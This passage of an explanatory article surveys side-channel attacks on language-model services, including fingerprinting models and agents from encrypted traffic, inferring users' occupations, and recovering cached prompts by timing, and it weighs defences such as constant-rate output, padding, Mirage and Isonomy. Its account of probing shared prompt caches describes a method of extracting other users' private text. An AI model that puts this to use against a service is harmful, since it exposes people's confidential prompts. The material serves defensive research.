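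The model was easier to identify than the category. From features of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction) alone, the classifier identified the model with 94 percent accuracy. It could also separate two models built on the same underlying network, one of which had extra scientific training. Accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with five candidate models to 92.2 percent with 20.

These were closed-world tests, so a model that the researchers had not included would still have received one of the listed names. Accuracy also fell when conditions changed. In a separate test, it was 93.2 percent when the settings matched those in training, but 69.5 percent when the researchers added instructions around each prompt and 75 percent when they set the temperature to 0.3. Carlini and Nasr had seen a similar effect on a commercial service, where their GPT-3.5 classifier suddenly failed after about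 a month.

The agent experiments used ten categories of task, such as fixing software bugs, analysing contracts and bargaining. Teams of two to five agents worked on each task, all using the same small model on the researchers' own server. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents. Without any size information, the classifier identified the category 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. From a single agent's traffic, with sizes included, it was right 66.5 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

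Padding alone would therefore not hide the task, because the order and timing of the work also reveal it. However, the classifier had partly learned how the teams were organised. Some teams had a central planner, while in others any agent could contact any other. When the researchers trained the classifier on one kind of team and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent.

### Recognising agents, and then their users

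An agent's traffic is more distinctive than a chatbot's because the agent does more than write text. An agent that draws pictures may send a short description, pause while it generates the image and then send a large file. One that searches the web produces a burst when it retrieves pages and another when it summarises them. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used such patterns to identify 50 agents. (A different Zhang led *Time Will Tell*.) They note that the major services were already grouping tokens and padding messages by then, and they considered these defences largely effective against attempts to reconstruct a conversation's text.

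The classifier, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in successive slices of time. It distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1 percent accuracy and the 50 agents with 86.7 percent accuracy. In an open-world test, users could also choose agents outside the list of 50, so the classifier first had to decide whether an agent was on the list. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Its median across agents was above 0.85 in the closed-world test and above 0.80 in the open-world test.

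The open-world result is more informative, but it doesn't show how AgentPrint would perform at a realistic base rate. OpenAI's store alone had more than 755,000 custom agents in October 2024. If almost everyone uses agents outside the list, even a small false-alarm rate produces more wrong identifications than right ones, as with the money-laundering detector.

The recordings also favoured the classifier. The researchers designed the prompts to make each agent use its main functions, because casual questions had produced ordinary chat traffic in which the agents were hard to tell apart. They assumed that the user talked to one agent at a time and that this traffic could be separated from the user's other online traffic.

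Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a record of which agents somebody uses could reveal their occupation. They simulated 3,306 users from 551 occupations that are relatively exposed to language models, and sorted the occupations into 12 groups. The correct group was among the classifier's top three guesses 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When they included all 923 occupations in their database, top-three accuracy fell to 58.9 percent.

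They also recruited 49 people who had used agents, and the top three guesses included the right occupational group 69.1 percent of the time. With so few people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The test started from participants' stated preferences among agents, so it is stronger evidence that agent use reveals a person's occupation than that intercepted packets do. In the simulations, the accuracy of inferring occupation rose almost in proportion to the classifier's accuracy in identifying agents, and it also rose with the number of different agents the observer had seen a person use. An eavesdropper who can watch someone for months can therefore infer more than the single-conversation tests suggest.

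## Whether a language model can be served in constant time

Almeida and colleagues formalised a definition under which a program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs and outputs look the same to an attacker. To apply this definition to a chatbot, a provider has to decide which inputs and outputs are public, and that depends on who the attacker is.

An eavesdropper sees the time and size of every encrypted packet, while the question and answer are secret. To reveal only that a conversation took place, a provider would have to produce identical traffic for every conversation, whether the model replies "Yes" or writes an essay. Cryptographers avoid this problem by treating message length as public. A provider could do the same and send tokens at equal intervals until the answer ends, but the end time would still reveal the answer's length. That length can reveal whether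 the model refused, which language it used or which class label it chose.

A probing client already knows how long their own answers are, but not whether somebody else's text is in the prompt cache. To keep that secret, a request that hits the cache must take as long as it would have if it had missed. Because a server's speed fluctuates, no two runs take exactly the same time, so *Isonomy* uses a statistical condition instead of requiring equal times. A defence is ε-secure if nobody who times one reply can tell a hit from a miss with probability above (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.07, the attacker is right at most 53.5 percent of the time.

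### Random delay

Adding random delays is the easiest defence to build, and Kocher calculated how little it achieves against an attacker who can repeat a measurement. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 timings when the running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The number of timings grows with the square of the noise, so a random delay with a standard deviation of 1 second raises it to

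$$\left(\frac{1000\ \text{ms}}{10\ \text{ms}}\right)^2 \times 1000 = 10^7$$

Since a delay cannot be negative, the average delay would have to be several seconds. Kocher thought ten million timings were probably more than most attackers could gather, but cryptographers usually want a much larger safety margin.

Noise works better against someone probing a prompt cache, because testing a guess puts the guessed text into the cache and spoils later tests. In the earlier example, a hit saved 0.38 seconds. With noise of 1 second, an attacker would be right about 58 percent of the time from one timing and about 95 percent from 75 independent timings. But the noise would delay customers, on average, by several times what the cache had saved them.

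An eavesdropper usually gets only one recording of each conversation, but a streamed answer contains hundreds of gaps. Suppose the average gap is 2 milliseconds longer for one kind of request than for another, and the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds to each gap. Over 500 gaps, the noise in the average falls to 20/√500, or about 0.9 milliseconds, which is less than half the 2-millisecond difference.

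Fake packets sent at random times add noise without delaying any real token. *Whisper Leak* tested them on recordings from eight models, with a classifier that used only timing data. The classifier's score fell most for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, from 83.6 to 75.9 percent. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it fell only from 82.2 to 81.7 percent.

### A fixed output rate

Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one token in each fixed-length time slot. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and keeps the others for later slots. With a slot every 10 milliseconds, they estimated almost no added delay but 50 to 300 percent more bandwidth. With a slot every 80 milliseconds, the extra bandwidth fell below 10 percent, but each token arrived 4 to 13 milliseconds later.

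The extra traffic and delay depend on how fast the model generates tokens. A server that produces a token every 20 milliseconds fills only half of its 10-millisecond slots, so it sends twice as many messages as it needs to. With 80-millisecond slots, it would produce four tokens for every one it could send, and a 300-token answer would take 24 seconds instead of 6. The small delays that Carlini and Nasr report for 80-millisecond slots are therefore plausible only for a service whose packets already arrived about every 80 milliseconds. A faster service would need shorter slots or more tokens in each packet.

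Sending output at a constant rate removes the information in the gaps between messages, provided that the empty messages are the same size as the real ones. Carlini and Nasr write that this defence will "thwart our attacks completely", but they excluded the length of the answer from their first experiments, and their description of the defence does not cover what happens when an answer ends.

An eavesdropper who sees a token in nearly every slot can count the slots and learn the answer's length almost exactly. *Time Will Tell* estimated GPT-4o's token counts only roughly from response times, because the pace varied with server load. A fixed rate would remove that variation and make the length easier to measure.

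Short slots can leak information even when two answers have the same length. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, 100 tokens took 0.8 seconds if the large model accepted every draft and 4 seconds if it rejected them all. With 10-millisecond slots, the answer with accepted drafts would take about 100 slots and the one with rejected drafts about 400, most of them empty. An eavesdropper could tell the two answers apart by when the stream stopped.

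To prevent this, the server must also control when the stream stops. BuFLO, a 2012 defence for web browsing, sends packets of one size at a fixed rate for at least a minimum duration, so that short pages all end at the same time. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) reports that BuFLO needs more than 100 percent extra bandwidth. A later design, Tamaraw, added 135 percent to the bandwidth and 78 percent to the delay on the Tor network.

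Padding text takes much less bandwidth than padding web pages. If a provider kept every stream going for 60 seconds, with a 200-byte packet every 80 milliseconds, each reply would use 750 packets and 150 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. The user would not have to wait for the dummy packets, since the real answer comes first. But an observer could still identify answers longer than 60 seconds, and could infer from a follow-up question sent after five seconds that the answer had been short.

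A provider could also round each answer's length up to one of a few permitted values, like the bucketing Köpf and Smith analysed for decryption times. If every stream ran to 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, its length would reveal at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. According to *Whisper Leak*, NetShaper, a 2024 system for general network traffic, shapes packet sizes and timing at periodic intervals and guarantees differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any observer can learn. The operator chooses the limit, and a stricter one uses more bandwidth and adds more delay.

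### Making fast replies look slow

A provider can keep a shared prompt cache and delay replies to prompts that hit it, so that their timing looks like that of misses. Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, adds this delay only for prompt openings that someone appears to be probing.

Recovering private text from a cache takes many guesses, each adding a different continuation to the same opening. Mirage therefore counts the new continuations each user sends after an opening the provider treats as sensitive. The first gets a normal reply. If a second follows quickly, Mirage puts the opening into lockdown for that user until about 138 seconds pass without further attempts.

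During lockdown, the GPU still uses the cache and generates tokens at full speed, but the gateway, the program that passes tokens on to the customer, delays them. Suppose the first token is ready after 150 milliseconds and the target is 418. The gateway delays that token and every later one by 268 milliseconds, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Delaying only the first token would create a new clue, because at 20 milliseconds a token, 13 more would pile up behind it and reach the customer in a burst.

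Mirage sets the target near the slow end of recent cache misses, at about the 97th percentile for a prompt of that length. Yan and Zhang also tried drawing the target from the whole range of miss times, which added only 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 35 for the slower target, but hid the hits less well. They tested both methods with a classifier that compared padded hits with real misses. They reported its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random hit and a random miss in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.67 when the target came from the whole range and 0.53 with the slower target.

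In tests on three models, the most successful of three published attacks recovered 92.4 percent of its targets without protection, but none recovered more than 0.4 percent with Mirage. Under heavy load, a server using Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one that gave each customer a separate cache. The table shows the median time to first token for a sensitive request to an 8-billion-parameter model.

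| Defence | Ordinary first request | Same request during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 ms | 151 ms |
| Mirage | 150 ms | 418 ms |
| Delay every sensitive request | 417 ms | 416 ms |

Some of the leak remains. Yan and Zhang convert the AUC of 0.53 into a gap of 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06 and estimate that an attacker would need about 17 delayed probes to learn one bit. But a classifier given only the times between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63 on the largest model, which converts to a gap of 0.26, or about four probes per bit. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that a stronger classifier would raise their estimate of the leak.

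Mirage also lets the first probe through on purpose. One guess seldom reveals a long secret, but an attacker may only want to know whether anyone has recently uploaded a particular contract. *Isonomy* objects that only the first probe matters, since it puts the text into the cache and makes later probes useless. A provider can reduce the number of allowed probes to zero, but every sensitive request then takes about 417 milliseconds, as in the last row of the table. Because Mirage keeps a separate count for each signed-in user, its protection also depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

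Yan and Zhang state that Mirage does not protect against leaks through token counts or hardware side channels. Delaying a stream does not change the number of tokens in it, and the stream still stops when the answer ends, so Mirage does little against an eavesdropper who measures the answer's length.

Kocher warned in 1996 that even if a program holds back its result until a set time, the computer's responsiveness or power consumption may change when the real work finishes. Some operating systems also show how much processor time each program has used. Mirage saves computing power by switching the GPU to other customers' requests as soon as it has finished with a hit. An attacker on the same hardware, like the one who timed reads from shared main memory, could still detect when the work stopped.

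### Many machines and many customers

Large services run many copies of a model and, when possible, send a request to a copy that has already cached the start of it. If the request had missed the cache, it might have gone to another copy with a different queue, so a defence that imitates a miss on the copy where the hit ran can add the wrong delay. *Isonomy* works out which copy a miss would have gone to and releases the reply when that copy would have finished. A version that used the queue where the hit ran had an upper estimate of 0.43 for the attacker's advantage, compared with 0.07 for the full design.

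One version of the system predicts the release time from the work waiting on that copy and adds a small random delay. On two GPUs, it kept 98.4 percent of the throughput of unprotected sharing, while separate caches for each account kept 94.5 percent. On up to eight GPUs, the attacker's estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The researchers sent fewer probes for the longest openings, so the test was less sensitive for those.

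The other version replaces the work the cache saved with an equal amount of other work, using other customers' prompts when they fit and dummy tokens when they don't. In one test, 39 percent of the tokens it computed were dummies, and it processed fewer requests than separate caches for each account would have allowed.

This version also showed that the time a model's arithmetic takes can vary. *Isonomy* assumes that the GPU takes the same time for any batch with the same numbers of tokens in the same positions, whatever the tokens are. In a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the time also depends on which ones the tokens use. On a lightly loaded server running one such model, timing revealed hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. With the real opening as the dummy text, the advantage was at most 0.034. KyberSlash exposed a similar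 mistake in cryptographic code, whose developers had assumed that division takes the same time for all numbers.

Sun and Xiao had criticised earlier defences because delaying a cache hit does not hide how it speeds up other customers' requests. In *Isonomy*, they tested whether this matters on commercial services. They sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token prompt to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then timed another short request sent right after it. They could tell from the first request's timing which prompt they had sent, with an advantage of 0.79 at OpenAI and at least 0.99 at the other two. They found no effect on the second request's timing beyond measurement noise. However, they tested only one small model from each company, and the effect on other customers is detectable on a server with a few GPUs.

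### The cost of the slowest case

Fonseca, Brezolin and Nogueira (2026), in *Mitigação de Ataques de Canal Lateral Temporal em Sistemas de Serving*, propose controlled delays that bring the response times of hits and misses closer together while still letting the server save computation. According to *Isonomy*, delaying every reply until a common target time also works across many machines. But the target must be late enough for the slowest miss, so every customer waits longer for the first token.

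Kocher made the same complaint about fixed-time cryptography, in which every operation must take as long as the slowest one. But the variation he measured was small. His exponentiations averaged 0.42 seconds with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds, so extending each one to five standard deviations above the average would add about 1.2 milliseconds, or 0.3 percent. In language-model serving, the variation comes from the speed-up itself, as in two examples from earlier sections.

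| Speed-up | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding, 100 tokens | 0.8 s | 4 s |
| Prompt cache, 4,000-token prompt | 0.02 s | 0.4 s |

If the provider makes every reply as slow as the slow case, customers gain nothing from caching or speculative decoding. The provider still saves computing power on a cache hit, but a discount would reveal the hit, so *Isonomy* reports and bills a hidden hit as a miss. The provider benefits less from speculative decoding, whose main advantage is a faster answer.

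A provider could choose a pace between the two extremes. In the speculative-decoding example, a rate of one token every 20 milliseconds would deliver 100 tokens in 2 seconds, half the time of the worst case. Text that the model writes faster than this would wait in a buffer, which could cover short difficult passages. Only an answer that used up its buffer would reveal that the model had fallen behind. The provider would have to measure how often that happened and for which subjects.

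### Whether encrypted traffic must leak

Liu and colleagues argue that some leakage is inevitable in any efficient encrypted system that carries different kinds of traffic. Their theorem applies to network traffic in general, and it compares two activities, such as visiting two websites. It has five conditions:

- The traffic of the two activities differs, on average, by at least Δ in some statistic, such as the total number of bytes.
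- A small change in the traffic causes only a small change in the statistic, at most *L* times as large.
- Encryption, padding and the network together change the traffic by at most *C* on average.
- The observer's measurements preserve at least a fraction ρ of any difference that remains.
- *C* is smaller than Δ/2*L*.

The changes on the way to the observer can move each activity's average by at most *LC*. Even if the two averages move towards each other, a difference of at least Δ − 2*LC* remains, and the last condition guarantees that it is above zero. If the two activities are equally likely, the best possible classifier is then right with probability at least

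$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho\,(\Delta - 2LC)}{4}$$

In Liu and colleagues' example, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and *LC* is 0.2, so the classifier is right at least 62 percent of the time.

Suppose medical answers average 600 packets, programming answers average 400, and padding changes either average by at most 50. The averages still differ by at least 100 packets. If the provider instead adds 200 packets to every programming answer, the averages become equal. *C* is then 200, above the limit of 100 set by the last condition, so the theorem no longer guarantees a leak.

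The theorem therefore does not cover a provider that shapes its traffic heavily enough to remove the difference. Liu and colleagues call leakage inevitable because they expect practical systems to reject such shaping, and they cite the overhead of BuFLO and Tamaraw as evidence. This argument is weaker for text chat, where doubling the traffic adds only kilobytes, although users would still notice long delays. The theorem also sets only a minimum for the leak, which may be tiny. In the example above, the minimum is about 0.04 bits.

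A small leak matters more when an observer can watch the same person repeatedly. Liu and colleagues show that the best classifier's error rate falls exponentially with the number of independent observations. They recommend that engineers set a budget for overhead, such as 10 percent more bandwidth and 50 milliseconds more delay, and minimise the leak within it.

### What providers use instead

No major provider or widely used serving program seems to have adopted equalised timing. The random padding that OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare add does not change the timing. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba group tokens, and *Whisper Leak* suggests they probably do so to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not to improve security.

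For prompt caches, providers separate accounts instead of delaying hits. Mirage runs on SGLang and *Isonomy* on vLLM, but both are research prototypes.

*Whisper Leak* recommends adding fake packets rather than sending packets at a constant rate, because fake packets don't slow the answer and providers can usually spare bandwidth more easily than time or computing power.
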